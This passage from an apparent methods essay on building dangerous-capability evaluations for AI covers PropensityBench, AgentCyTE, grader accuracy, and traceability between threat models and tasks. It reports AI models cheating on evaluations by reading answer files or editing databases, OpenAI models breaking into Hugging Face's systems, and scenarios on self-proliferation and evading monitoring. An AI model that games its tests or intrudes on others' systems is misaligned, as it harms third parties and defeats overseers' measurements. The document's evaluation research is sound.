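Each scenario starts from a seed that people define by hand. The seed consists of a domain, an environment, a role and a dangerous capability. The four domains are cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, in which an AI system spreads or preserves itself without human oversight. Each domain has eight environments, which are workplaces with about five roles each. The researchers listed 30 dangerous capabilities and decided which were relevant to each role. The paper also gives the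 number as 50, perhaps because it counts individual cyber techniques. The cyber capabilities come from MITRE's catalogue of attacker behaviour, but the researchers had to create their own list for self-proliferation.

A language model then builds the scenario in five stages. The payroll example in the table is invented.

| Stage | What the language model writes | Payroll example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. States | The starting point, the safe outcome and the harmful outcome | An employee's new bank details are waiting; they go through with approval, or through a manager's stolen login |
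| 2. Tools and facts | What the agent knows at first, what it can find out, and its tools | Tools that look up the employee and the request, one that submits the change properly and one that uses the stolen login |
| 3. Policies | The agent's duties and the consequences of using the harmful tool | Using the login would expose everyone's salary |
| 4. Task message | The request that starts the work | "Please update these details before payday" |
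| 5. Pressure messages | Twelve increasingly forceful messages for each kind of pressure | Reminders from a colleague, then a manager, then the board |

The scenario runs as a state machine. From an idle state, the agent can call tools that look up facts, and each call returns it to the idle state with more information. Once it has enough, it moves to a decision state and calls either the safe tool or the harmful one. In principle, both complete the task, but during the test the safe tool always returns an error attributed to a fault in the company's software. The agent then goes back to the idle state, and only the harmful tool can complete the task.

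Sehwag and colleagues define each lookup tool only by the facts it requires and the facts it returns. The tools therefore need very little code, and a program can check by graph search whether the agent can gather everything the safe tool requires. If *K*₀ is the set of facts the agent knows at the start, the search amounts to repeating

*K*ᵢ₊₁ = *K*ᵢ ∪ {facts returned by every tool whose required facts are all in *K*ᵢ}

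until the set stops growing. The scenario passes if the final set contains every fact that the safe tool requires.

Suppose the payroll agent has only an employee's name. One tool looks up the staff number from the name, and another looks up the request number from the staff number. If the safe tool requires the request number and an approval code, the search collects the name and both numbers, then stops. No tool returns the approval code, so the program rejects the scenario. This check is valuable for any evaluation because it finds missing information before a target model fails for lack of it.

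Other automatic tests and a language-model judge check the output of each stage, and the language model redoes any stage that fails. Afterwards, 54 reviewers in 13 countries, with degrees in subjects such as chemistry, biology and computer science, answered ten questions about the scenarios' realism and coherence. The team removed scenarios that the reviewers flagged as incoherent.

The finished benchmark has 979 scenarios. Each one runs under six kinds of pressure: time, money, scarce resources, threats to the agent itself, offers of power and weak oversight. This makes 5,874 tasks but only 979 different situations, because the six versions of a scenario share the same workplace, tools and facts.

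### Measuring capability instead of willingness

PropensityBench measures a model's willingness to use harmful tools rather than its capability to do harm. The harmful tools take no inputs, so an agent needs no skill to use them. Gemini 2.5 Pro used them in an average of 79% of scenarios across the four domains, but this doesn't show whether the model could have done the harmful work itself. The result also depends on how the generator words the task. When the researchers gave the harmful tools innocent-sounding names and left their descriptions and warnings unchanged, the share of scenarios in which OpenAI's o4-mini used them rose from 15.8% to 59.3%.

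To measure capability, an evaluator would have to replace the harmful tool with the tasks it simulates. The payroll agent would get a mailbox, a staff directory and a payroll system, and would have to obtain the login on its own. The evaluator would remove the warnings and pressure messages, because they test what the agent chooses to do, and would also need a version of the target model that rarely refuses.

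The graph search would then no longer show that the task is solvable. In PropensityBench, the tools complete the task once the agent has the right facts. In a capability task, an agent can have every fact and still need to write a working program or a persuasive message. The best evidence that such a task is solvable is that a person or another program has already solved it in the same environment.

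A solvable task may also fail to represent the threat. Suppose the threat model describes a group that must get a login from a clerk who has good reason to protect it, but the generator puts the clerk's password in a shared file and provides a tool that opens the file. The search finds a path, but a target model that follows it shows only that it can open a file.

The search can also reject good tasks. A capable agent might infer the clerk's email address from the pattern of other addresses at the company, but if no tool returns the address, the search finds no path and the program discards the task. A generator that has to pass this check would therefore tend to supply every fact through a tool, which makes the tasks easier to verify but leaves less for the target model to infer.

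### Constraining the language model with a schema

A schema is a formal list of the fields a file may contain and the values each field may take. *AgentCyTE* (Rodriguez, Acosta and colleagues, 2025) uses one to generate practice networks for cybersecurity training. A user describes a network in ordinary language, and a language model converts the description into a file for CORE, a program that emulates networks. The file specifies the machines, their connections and services, the traffic between them and the firewall rules. The security weaknesses come from an existing catalogue, so the language model doesn't have to invent them.

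The language models rarely produced a valid file in a single attempt. When Rodriguez, Acosta and colleagues showed a model its error and asked for a correction, it often repeated the same failed fix. So they had it propose several explanations for the error, write a different fix for each, test all of them and keep the best. They repeated this for up to six rounds, with five fixes in each.

| Language model | Valid on one attempt | Valid with the loop, file written from scratch |
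|---|---|---|
| Claude | 17% | 84% |
| GPT-4 | 19% | 92% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 28% | 94% |

When the models only had to edit an existing file, at least 95% of the results were valid.

The loop's advantage may come partly from having more attempts. It can test 30 fixes after the first draft, and 31 independent attempts with a 17% chance each would produce at least one valid file more than 99% of the time (1 − 0.83³¹). Attempts by one model are not independent, so fresh drafts would do worse. Even so, the figures do not show how much the models gained from studying their errors. That uncertainty hardly matters for a generator, since a program can discard invalid files with little computation.

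A more important limitation is that "valid" meant only that the file fitted the schema or loaded without errors. Many of the rules the loop learned specified permitted values, such as the five allowed patterns of network traffic. A file can follow all these rules and still describe a network in which a firewall blocks the only route to the target.

It can be hard to tell whether a valid network matches the request. In one of the paper's examples, a person used the system's own interface to ask for a network with five weaknesses that an attacker could exploit remotely. The description of the finished network lists two vulnerable machines, and the walkthrough explains weaknesses in three services. All five weaknesses may be there, since a machine can have several, but checking the network against the schema would not show whether they are.

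The system includes a better check, in which every machine tries to contact every other and the user compares the results with the firewall rules. Combined with an attack graph, the results could show whether each machine on the intended route can reach the next, but not whether an attacker could exploit the weakness at each point.

### Multiplying and evolving tasks

A generator can produce many more scenarios from one that works. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to write 1,072 scenarios, 67 for each of 16 kinds of risky behaviour, from expert examples and a schema for each family of scenarios. Claude Opus 4.7 checked their quality, and human experts inspected a sample. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) starts from 20 scenarios, each combining a motive, a harmful capability and a way to evade monitoring, and writes 20 variants of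 each with different surface details. By the formula for near-duplicates, these 400 cases would contain as much information as about 38 independent ones if results for variants of the same scenario had a correlation of 0.5.

A generator may produce more varied scenarios if it cannot see its earlier ones. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) withholds them because a language model that sees existing scenarios tends to make only minor changes to them. A separate critic then enforces diversity. The method depends heavily on this critic because the generator cannot check whether it is repeating a scenario.

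Evolutionary search varies scenarios more systematically. A program starts with a set of scenarios, alters some or combines parts of two, scores the results, keeps the best and repeats. Engineers already use this method to test autonomous systems. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) cites a program that evolved difficult obstacle-avoidance scenarios and uncovered failures that manual and random testing often missed.

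A threat needs a structured description before a program can alter it in this way. Shanghai AI Lab describes each threat by its deployment environment, its source and the capability it requires. In its hacking tests, for example, the environment is an isolated computer with security tools, and the source is a moderately skilled attacker who uses an AI agent. The lab matched this description to 40 existing challenges. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the next version of the lab's report, adds 17 more complex scenarios to the tests of autonomous attacks, for a total of 32 environments. An evolutionary program could vary the three parts separately, for instance by keeping the attacker and the capability but moving the attack to a larger network.

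The hardest part is choosing the score for selecting tasks. In an obstacle-avoidance test, a collision is usually a failure worth studying, but in a capability evaluation, a model may fail only because the task is broken. A program that keeps the tasks a target model fails will therefore favour broken tasks, while one that keeps the tasks the model solves will favour trivial ones. A more sensible score is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. It is zero for tasks that the model always fails or always solves, and highest when the model succeeds half the time.

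If the program selects tasks that a model solves about half the time, that model will score about 50% on the finished evaluation whatever its ability, and a developer can't use the result to determine whether it has crossed a threshold. The evaluator should use other models to select tasks, and should keep some important tasks that those models never solve, as long as a person or a program has solved them.

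Evolution can also make tasks longer without making them harder in any relevant way. *OpenART* (2026), which applies "environment evolution" to security tests of AI agents, first checks that each scenario runs. It then counts the tool calls and measures the longest chain in which each call depends on an earlier one. In the payroll evaluation, a short chain would be a useful warning sign. If a task is meant to cover A-B-B-C-D-E but one tool call completes it, the generator has probably left in a shortcut. A long chain proves less, because a generator can pad it with pointless lookups.

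### What each method guarantees

The guarantees in the table hold only if the program works correctly and has enough time to finish.

| Method | What it guarantees | What it leaves to review |
|---|---|---|
| Graph walk | The sequences meet the coverage criterion | Missing steps in the graph, and conditions that rule out a sequence |
| Model checker | A run that obeys the stated conditions, or proof that there is none | Whether the description matches the threat, and whether the run takes a shortcut |
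| Fixed translation rules, as for the car controller | The same sequence always becomes the same concrete test | Any detail that the formal description omits |
| Graph search over facts, as in PropensityBench | The agent can gather the facts that the intended tool needs | Realism, relevance to the threat and any step that takes skill |
| Schema with a repair loop, as in AgentCyTE | Every file the program accepts has permitted fields and values | Whether the network contains the intended route and matches the request |
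| Expansion from examples with quotas | A set number of tasks in each category | Whether the tasks differ in ways that matter |
| Evolutionary search | The program keeps the highest-scoring tasks it finds | Whether the score favours tasks that are broken, trivial or irrelevant |

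## Deciding what counts as success on a task

A generated payroll task can run correctly, be solvable and match the threat model, but still give the wrong result because its grader misjudges what the target model did. Software engineers struggled to automate this kind of judgment long before language models could write tests.

### The oracle problem

A program can easily generate a million test inputs for a tax calculator. To check the outputs, an engineer needs the correct tax for each input, which would require a second calculator that they already trust. Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) call this the test oracle problem in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. By then, researchers had worked on generating inputs for nearly four decades, but none of their advances helped to check the outputs.

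Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by where the oracle comes from. The payroll examples in the table are invented.

| Source of the oracle | Publications | Software example | Payroll example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A formal specification | 317 | The output that the specification requires | A rule that the group's account number must appear in the payroll database |
| Other material | 245 | An earlier version of the program | A record of a person completing the same task |
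| Obvious faults | 76 | A crash | An alert from the company's security system |
| No automatic oracle | 56 | A person checks the output | A fraud investigator reads the forged request |

An oracle is sound if it accepts only correct behaviour, and complete if it accepts all correct behaviour. In general it can't be both, so an evaluator has to decide whether a false pass or a false fail is worse. *TinyMonOS* (2026), about an operating system written entirely by AI, calls a false pass the most dangerous output an oracle can produce, because the AI agent writing the code trusts it. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a false fail is usually worse, because it hides a capability.

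Twelve of the operating system's defects were in its oracles. One test wrote values to an array and read them back with the same wrong formula, so the two mistakes cancelled out and the test passed. A generator that writes both a sample solution and a grader can make a similar mistake. If both use the wrong staff number for the victim, the sample solution passes, but a target model that changes the right employee's bank details fails.

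### Why a threat model rarely defines success

A threat model describes the harm at the end of a plan, but most tasks test one step that does no harm by itself. The evaluator therefore needs a sign of success that appears during the test, and even a clearly worded threat model seldom includes one.

For the step in which the group obtains the clerk's login, a grader could pass the target model when it states the correct password, when the password opens the payroll system, or when the model opens the system without setting off an alert. All three criteria fit the written threat model, but a target model could easily meet the first and fail the last.

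A state in the attack graph should count as reached if the next step can start from it. To change the bank details, for example, the group needs a login that works when they use it, so a password that expired yesterday is not enough.

This rule is harder to apply when the next step takes place outside the computer. A laboratory protocol is useful to an actor only if someone with the actor's skills can follow it. Only a laboratory study could show that directly, and nobody should run one for the most dangerous work. Evaluators therefore have to rely on indirect signs, such as an expert's opinion of the written protocol.

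### Choosing a grader

| Grader | What it examines | Threats that suit it | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-state check | The environment after the run | Cyberattacks and other actions that a computer can simulate in full | Accepts a result that the model reached by a shortcut |
| Reference answer | Whether the answer matches a stored one | Steps that depend on facts or calculations | Rejects a different correct answer, or accepts a lucky guess |
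| Rubric applied by experts | Several qualities of a free-form answer | Planning and laboratory advice, which nobody can safely try out | Experts disagree, and they are too slow for thousands of answers |
| Rubric applied by a judge | The same qualities | The same threats, when there are too many answers for experts | Scores are consistently higher or lower than the experts' |

Cybersecurity has the best automatic checks because a program can test the result. Language models that search for software flaws often report ones that do not exist, and people cannot check every report. *AnyPoC* (2026) describes a system that uses AI to write a test intended to trigger each reported flaw. Running the test provides evidence of whether the flaw exists.

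A check can also be too strict. Liang and colleagues give the example of a sorting function. If the requirement doesn't specify the order of items that rank equally, a test that accepts only one order will reject correct programs. Similarly, a grader for the whole payroll fraud should not require the target model to use the clerk's login, because the model can also get the money with a forged request.

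Reference answers take little effort to use, but they work best for questions with one short answer. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, tested 12 commercial models on 3,773 multiple-choice questions in biology and chemistry. Only 304 of the questions were specific to a hazard, and the rest covered the underlying general science.

Guessing inflates such scores too. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, it scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 44% in chemistry would then mean that it knew only about 25% of the answers. (FUSE allows for guessing with a statistical model of each question's difficulty.)

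FUSE scores free-form answers on four criteria, each worth 25 points: how complete the answer is, how easily someone could carry it out, how accessible the resources are, and how far the answer goes beyond public information. The last criterion is the closest to uplift, and three experts agreed on it least. Their average scores for the same 50 answers were 4.4, 4.1 and 9.8. If experts can't agree on how much an answer adds to public sources, a judge has no clear standard to match.

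### Whether language models write graders for the intended behaviour

When a language model writes a test for a faulty program, it may treat whatever the program does as correct. In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) tested this with code from 24 Java projects. They showed four language models an assertion, the line in a test that states the expected result, and asked whether it was correct. Each model judged correct assertions alongside the correct program and versions with a planted fault.

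When given the most information about the code, GPT-4o-mini accepted 60% of the correct assertions if the program was correct, but 47% if it was faulty. DeepSeek V3's acceptance rate fell from 55% to 39%. Replacing descriptive test and variable names with meaningless ones lowered accuracy by up to 15 percentage points, which suggests that the models inferred the intended behaviour partly from names.

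The software around the language model can make the problem worse. *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs* (Mathews and Nagappan, 2024) examines tools that keep only tests that pass on the current program. If the program is faulty, these tools reject tests that reveal the fault and keep tests that treat the faulty behavior as correct.

The problem persists in more recent work. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) planted faults in 145 real changes to three Python libraries. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed but some other test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, then wrote tests from the faulty code.

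Depending on the library, 8% to 17% of its tests enforced the fault, meaning they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault. Most of the others gave the same result on both versions. In one case, the fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so the program's default call produced an error, and Claude wrote a test that required the error. Between 83% and 91% of the enforcing tests still enforced their faults at the end of the project history the researchers followed.

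Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, found much the same with other models. Only about 3% of the tests the models wrote from buggy code caught the bug.

One remedy is to hide the program from the model that writes the oracle. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) gives the model a description of the task and the test's inputs but not the faulty program. Ma and Eisty (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, had five models write oracles from plain-language requirements for ten real bugs. The oracles agreed more with the requirements than with the program. However, Ma and Eisty wrote the requirements by comparing the faulty code with the corrected code, so each requirement already described the behaviour being tested. Threat models rarely describe that behaviour so specifically.

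A bug in the generated environment can mislead the generator, just as a faulty program can. Suppose the simulated payroll system has a bug that lets anyone change bank details without a login. A generator that studies this system before writing the grader may count such a change as success. It may also relax the grader after seeing target models fail. Liang and colleagues cite a study of a similar "self-repair trap", in which a model that repeatedly repaired its tests tended towards assertions that were easier to pass.

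It is safer to write the success condition in words, from the threat model, before the generator has access to the environment. The threat model's author can approve that condition. The generator can then use the environment to fill in details such as file names. Later repairs can change those details but not the condition.

### Ranking models with a judge

FUSE compares a judge's scores with those of experts. It rates models from 0 to 100 on how well they resist repeated requests for dangerous help (the defence score) and how usable their answers are when they comply (the harm score). The main judge was GPT-4o-mini. Three experts in chemical and biological safety independently scored 50 of the conversations and 50 of the answers without seeing the judge's scores.

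| | Defence score | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| What a high score means | Safer | More harmful |
| Experts' average | 58.7 | 42.0 |
| Judge's average | 82.5 | 60.4 |
| Difference | +23.8 | +18.4 |
| Rank correlation between judge and experts | 0.78 | 0.63 |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean the judge ranked everything in the same order as the experts. The judge kept much of the experts' order but scored too high on both scales, so it understated the danger on the defence scale and overstated it on the harm scale. If a developer had set a threshold of 50 for the average harm score, the experts' average for these answers would be below it and the judge's above it.

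The judge's error depends on what it is scoring, so subtracting the average difference would not solve the problem. Its defence score was typically 3.5 points too high for conversations that most of the experts considered safe, and 46 points too high for those they considered unsafe. If 23.8 points were subtracted from every score, the judge would still typically rate the unsafe conversations as safer than they were, by about 22 points.

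Jin and colleagues therefore use the judge to rank models but not to measure absolute risk. The evidence for ranking is stronger on defence than on harm. Their main judge and the average of five other judges ranked the 12 models almost identically on defence (a correlation of 0.99) but agreed less on harm (0.78), partly because GPT-4o-mini gave relatively high scores to other GPT models. The 12 models' average harm scores were also within 9 points of each other, so a modest error could change their order. A newer judge might do better, but an evaluator would need to check it against experts again before comparing its scores with a threshold.

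FUSE gives empty replies nearly full marks for defence, and three Claude models returned nothing in 68% to 79% of turns, probably because a filter outside the model had blocked the reply. Giving marks for empty replies is reasonable when scoring the product a customer uses. In a capability evaluation, however, an empty reply is a missing result, because it gives no evidence about what the model can do.

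### How grading errors distort rare successes

A grader can be right about 95% of the time and still give a misleading score if real successes are rare. Suppose a target model succeeds in 2% of runs, and the grader passes 90% of the successes and 5% of the failures. In 1,000 runs, it passes 18 of the 20 successes and 49 of the 980 failures. The reported success rate is 6.7%, and 49 of the 67 passes, nearly three quarters, are false.

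In general, if *s* is the true success rate, *a* the share of successes that the grader recognises and *f* the share of failures that it passes, the reported rate is

*r* = *sa* + (1 − *s*)*f*

With this grader, reported rates are too high when the true rate is below one third and too low when it is above. A model that succeeds 80% of the time would score 73%. The errors also understate improvement, so if the true rate doubles from 2% to 4%, the reported rate rises only from 6.7% to 8.4%.

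An evaluator who knows *a* and *f* can work backwards to the true rate:

*s* = (*r* − *f*) / (*a* − *f*)

For low success rates, this correction depends heavily on *f*. A reported rate of 6.7% becomes an estimate of 3.1% if the evaluator believes that the grader passes 4% of failures, but 0.8% if they believe it passes 6%. Distinguishing a 4% rate from a 6% rate would require checking thousands of failed runs by hand.

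Having people review every pass is often easier. In the example, they would read 67 runs, remove the 49 false passes and report a rate of 1.8%. They would still miss the two successes that the grader wrongly failed among the other 933 runs. When a threat model implies that even one success matters, reviewers should also read some of the failed runs, starting with those that got furthest through the task.

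### Success without the capability

Even an accurate final-state check can pass a model that lacks the capability. In the payroll task, a target model might find the grader's answer file, edit the database directly, or write a message that appears to come from the simulated clerk. The bank details would change, but the run would provide no evidence about whether the model could deceive a real clerk.

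Cheating can change a result enough to matter, as it did in METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4. It can also make two equally incapable models look very different.

Suppose neither of two models can obtain the clerk's login without cheating. One cheats in 1% of runs and the other in 51%, and the grader passes every cheating run. The first model would score 1%, but the second would cross a 50% threshold without having the capability. How often a model cheats also depends on the task, since a model can cheat only where the environment allows it.

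Counting every cheating run as a failure can make a model look less capable than it is. If a model cheats in 51% of runs and succeeds in 60% of the rest, its score is about 29%, well below what it could score if it always tried the task honestly. The evaluator should close the shortcut and run the task again.

Cheating may itself be important evidence. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems were cheating on their evaluation, but breaking into another company is a dangerous capability. Evaluators should record such a run separately from ordinary successes and failures.

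A program could use the attack graph to flag suspicious runs, such as any in which the bank details change even though the clerk never accepted a request and nobody used the clerk's login. A person would then have to read each flagged run, because the model may have cheated or found a realistic route that the graph lacks.

### One success or reliable success

A model that can do something once may not do it reliably. Konstantinou and colleagues asked models to write five assertions for each test. When GPT-4o-mini had the fullest information about the code, 72% of its assertions passed on the correct program, but at least one of the five passed in 97% of the tests.

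If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent try at a task, its chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and its chance of succeeding every time is *p*ᵏ. An average score across tasks isn't enough to calculate either. Suppose two models each score 60% on a set of tasks. One always solves the same 60% of the tasks, while the other solves every task 60% of the time. With five tries per task, the first model still solves 60% of the tasks at least once, but the second solves 99%. If success requires solving a task on all five tries, the first scores 60% and the second 8%. Evaluators should therefore report results for each task as well as the average.

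The threat model should determine which measure to use. If a group can try many passwords and see immediately which one works, a single success is enough. If a clerk would call the police after one suspicious request, the success rate on the first try matters most. Reliability also matters when the actor cannot recognise a good answer. A novice who receives ten laboratory protocols, one of them correct, may have to try them all to find it, which could take months. An evaluation that counts any success in ten tries assumes that the actor can tell which answer is correct.

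Counting a task as solved if any attempt passes also magnifies grading errors. If a model cannot do the task but the grader passes 5% of failed attempts, the model has a 40% chance of at least one pass in ten independent attempts and a 92% chance in 50.

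## Tracing each task back to the threat model

A sound grader can establish that the target model completed a task, but a reviewer can't learn anything about the threat from that result without knowing which part of the threat model the task tests. A traceability link records this connection. Software engineers have linked requirements to tests for decades, and have measured how useful the links are and how often people get them wrong.

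### Links in both directions

Tracing forwards means starting from a statement in the threat model and finding the tasks that test it. If there are none, the statement is untested. Tracing backwards means starting from a task and finding the statement that justifies it. An evaluation can pass one check and fail the other. For example, ten tasks about forged requests may all be justified by the threat model while no task tests the login. A set of tasks that covers every statement may also include irrelevant ones that change the score.

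DO-178C, the standard that American and European regulators accept for aircraft software, requires developers to trace each requirement to the tests that verify it and each test back to its requirement. It also requires them to justify or remove any code that no requirement explains.

### A matrix for the payroll fraud

A traceability matrix lists statements down one side and tests along the other. The payroll text describes six steps. Suppose a generator has written seven tasks for them:

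- T1: find the payroll clerk in a staff directory
- T2: write a request that a simulated clerk accepts
- T3: win over a clerk who has already refused once
- T4: obtain the clerk's login
- T5: change the bank details with a login that the evaluator supplies
- T6: find the clerk, obtain the login and change the details in a single run
- T7: take the company's website offline

| Statement in the threat model | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | T5 | T6 | T7 |
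|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group identifies a payroll clerk | ✓ | | | | | ✓ | |
| The clerk accepts a forged request | | ✓ | ✓ | | | | |
| The group tries again after a refusal | | | ✓ | | | | |
| The group obtains the clerk's login | | | | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| The group changes the details itself | | | | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| The group withdraws the money | | | | | | | |

The last row is empty, so no task tests whether the group can withdraw the money. The last column is also empty, so T7 tests nothing that the threat model describes. A program can find both faults by counting the ticks in each row and column.

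The evaluator can fill the empty row by writing a task, or record why there isn't one, for example because the simulated company has no bank. T7's column may be empty because the threat model's author forgot that an outage could distract the payroll staff. If so, the threat model needs another sentence. If not, the evaluator should remove T7, because it distorts the score. A target model that solves T7 and two of the other six tasks scores 43%, compared with 33% without T7.

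The matrix leaves out the statement that the group has no technical staff. That statement determines what help the instructions can give, so it affects every task. Adding it as a seventh row would put a tick in every column, including T7's, and no column could ever be empty. Statements about the actor therefore belong in a separate list.

### What to redo when a sentence changes

Suppose the author learns that the company has tightened its security, and changes "obtain the clerk's login" to "obtain the clerk's login and a one-time code from the clerk's phone".

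| Task | Effect of the change |
|---|---|
| T4 | The environment and the grader must now require the code |
| T6 | The same, as part of a longer run |
| T5 | The login that the evaluator supplies no longer opens the payroll system, so the task needs a new starting point |
| T1, T2, T3 | None |

The changed row of the matrix has ticks for T4 and T6, but not for T5. The evaluator can find T5 from the attack graph, where the step of changing the details starts from the state "clerk's login obtained", whose meaning has changed. The evaluator therefore has to check the tasks linked to the changed statement and the tasks for the steps that follow it. Someone could reread all the tasks if there were only seven, but a generator may have written a thousand.

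Some of the old results are still useful. The new T4 is harder, so a target model that failed the old version would almost certainly fail this one too and doesn't need to be retested. A model that passed does need a new test, because its pass no longer shows that it can get the group into the payroll system. If the company had relaxed its security instead, only the models that failed would need retesting.

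A program can flag changes to the threat model only if each link from a task to a threat-model statement stores the statement's exact wording, the version of the task and any decision about an ambiguous phrase. The program can then compare the stored wording with the current text. If the actor changes, for example because a security specialist joins the group, the program should flag every task.

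### The missing links from a statement to its source

The matrix links each task to the text of the threat model but doesn't record the reasons behind that text. In the payroll threat model, for example, the group tries again after a refusal. That detail may come from a real case an investigator described, or the author may have guessed.

In the classic study of the subject, *An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem*, Gotel and Finkelstein (1994) found that missing links of this kind caused most traceability problems. They spent a year investigating why traceability kept failing although companies had plenty of tools for it. They reviewed over 100 tools and research products, and gathered evidence from more than 100 practitioners through focus groups, questionnaires, interviews and observation. The practitioners did not agree on what "traceability" meant.

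Gotel and Finkelstein divided a requirement's life into the stages before and after it enters the written specification. Existing tools mainly helped engineers with the later stage, when they can link the requirement to designs, code and tests. In the earlier stage, the requirement develops out of conversations, documents and compromises between people who want different things. Most of the problems that practitioners blamed on poor traceability came from a lack of links to this earlier stage.

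Several causes reinforced each other. The people who could record the links got little benefit from doing so, and their organisations treated the work as optional. Those who later needed the links could not say in advance what they would want to know. Interest in a requirement's origins faded once the customer had signed off the specification, and some of the knowledge was tacit and hard to write down. Even a well-organised record could go out of date.

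When practitioners couldn't find what they needed in the records, they asked someone. They agreed that the most useful information was the ultimate source of a requirement and the names of the people who had worked on it. The problem they mentioned most often was being unable to find or reach those people. Listing contributors in a document did not solve this problem, because responsibilities changed and people left.

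Mucha, Kaufmann and Riehle (2024) reviewed 77 articles from 1992 to 2022 on linking requirements to their origins. They concluded that researchers had studied these links much less than the links from requirements to code and other later material.

Secrecy can also make it hard to trace a task back to the evidence behind the threat model. In the biothreat project, Ackerman and colleagues link every prompt to the levels above it in their hierarchy, so a reader with access can trace a question up to a broad category of activity. They argue that benchmarks should cover operational matters such as choosing a target, partly because AI models gave a lot of operational help in their own earlier experiments. But they cannot describe those experiments because of non-disclosure agreements and security concerns. The secrecy may well be justified, but it prevents outsiders from checking the evidence.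 A threat model could at least record the kind of source behind each statement, the source's age and who may inspect it.

Asking the writer why a sentence is there doesn't work when the writer is a language model. A later run of the same model can produce an explanation, but it will be a new one, because that run has no memory of the original reason.

### What links are worth, and how well people correct them

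*Do developers benefit from requirements traceability* (Mäder and Egyed, 2016) measured the benefit directly. It gave 71 people real maintenance tasks from two software projects, half with traceability links and half without. Participants sketched their solutions on paper, so that programming skill would matter less. With links, they were 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions, or nearly twice as many correct solutions per hour. Revising an evaluation after the threat model changes is similar work, because someone again has to find everything the change affects. These figures don't include the work of creating the links.

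A program can reduce that effort by proposing links for a person to check. Researchers score the proposed links on precision (the share that are correct) and recall (the share of all correct links that were proposed).

Researchers at two American universities tested how well people do this checking. They gave each student a set of proposed links between the 32 requirements and 17 tests of a small program that formats Java code. Of the 544 possible pairs, the researchers had agreed that 23 were true links. They chose the precision and recall of each student's set in advance.

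*Automated Requirements Traceability* (Cuddeback, 2010), which covers the first 33 participants, reports that the final sets tended to converge on a similar precision and recall wherever the students had started. *On Human Analyst Performance in Assisted Requirements Tracing* (Dekhtyar, Dekhtyar and colleagues), which extended the experiments to 84 participants, says of the early results that almost all the students who received the worst sets improved them greatly, while almost all those who received the best sets made them less accurate.

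Part of this pattern arises because a nearly perfect set has little room to improve and a terrible one has little room to get worse, but the damage to the good sets still matters. Stronger reasons for caution are that the participants were students with about an hour for the work, their extra credit did not depend on its quality, and everyone traced the same small program. They also disagreed about which links were true, so some of their "errors" may have been defensible.

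Still, *Towards Overcoming Human Analyst Fallibility in the Requirements Tracing Process* (Cuddeback, Dekhtyar and colleagues, 2011) calls for a different way of designing the whole process because of this finding. For generated evaluations, the finding means that a reviewer's approval of a matrix guarantees less than it seems to, and that the better a generator's links become, the more likely a hurried reviewer is to make them worse. A simple precaution is to send every link the reviewer adds or deletes to a second person, who doesn't know whether the generator or the reviewer proposed it.

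### Links that language models propose

Language models can also recover links after the tests exist. In *TraceLLM*, Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine (2026) asked eight models whether pairs of documents were linked. For a healthcare system, their best-scoring method matched descriptions of how people use the system to test cases with a precision of 0.58 and a recall of 0.93. At those rates, it would find 93 of 100 true links and also propose 67 false ones. Matching requirements to designs in an aerospace system was harder, with a precision of 0.40 and a recall of 0.82. The models all date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

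Small changes in prompt wording had large effects. During development, the researchers changed the question from whether a design "fulfils" a requirement to whether it "directly fulfils" it. Precision rose from 0.38 to 0.49 and recall did not change. However, a prompt containing "directly" led the smallest Llama model to reject nearly every pair.

Alturayeif and colleagues chose their method by a score called F2, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* but gives more weight to recall:

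*F*₂ = 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*)

Accepting false links makes sense if a person will remove them afterwards. In a threat-model matrix, a false link is more dangerous than a missing one because it makes an untested step look tested, so nobody investigates. If a missing link makes a tested step look untested, a reviewer who investigates will soon find the task. Suppose a program compares an untested statement with 40 tasks and wrongly links 2% of unrelated pairs. If the errors are independent, the statement has a 55% chance (1 − 0.98⁴⁰) of getting at least one false link, which would make it look covered.

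An evaluator might therefore prefer the version of the healthcare prompt without worked examples, even though its *F*₂ was 0.79 rather than 0.83. Its precision was 0.72 and its recall 0.80, so for 100 true links it would propose about 31 false ones, less than half as many as the version with examples.

It would be simpler to record the links while generating the tests. Folorunsho and Reza's June 2026 survey of 26 studies found no method that did this formally and with full automation for requirements in unrestricted language. Only three studies produced a formal record of which test belonged to which requirement, and all three required people to write the requirements in a controlled form of English or a fixed template. The fully generative systems based on language models produced no such record. One system came close by extracting "if" statements from ordinary text and linking each test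 to the statement it came from.

Folorunsho and Reza present the loss of traceability with freer input as a trade-off, but it looks more like an omission by the builders than a necessary consequence. A pipeline could number the statements in a threat model, give the generator one at a time and store the number with each task. That record would accurately show which statement the generator received, but not whether the finished task tests it, because the generator may have strayed from the statement.

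### Why a stated reason is not evidence

Most generators will explain why a task tests a given statement, but a language model can write a plausible explanation even when the task doesn't test that statement.

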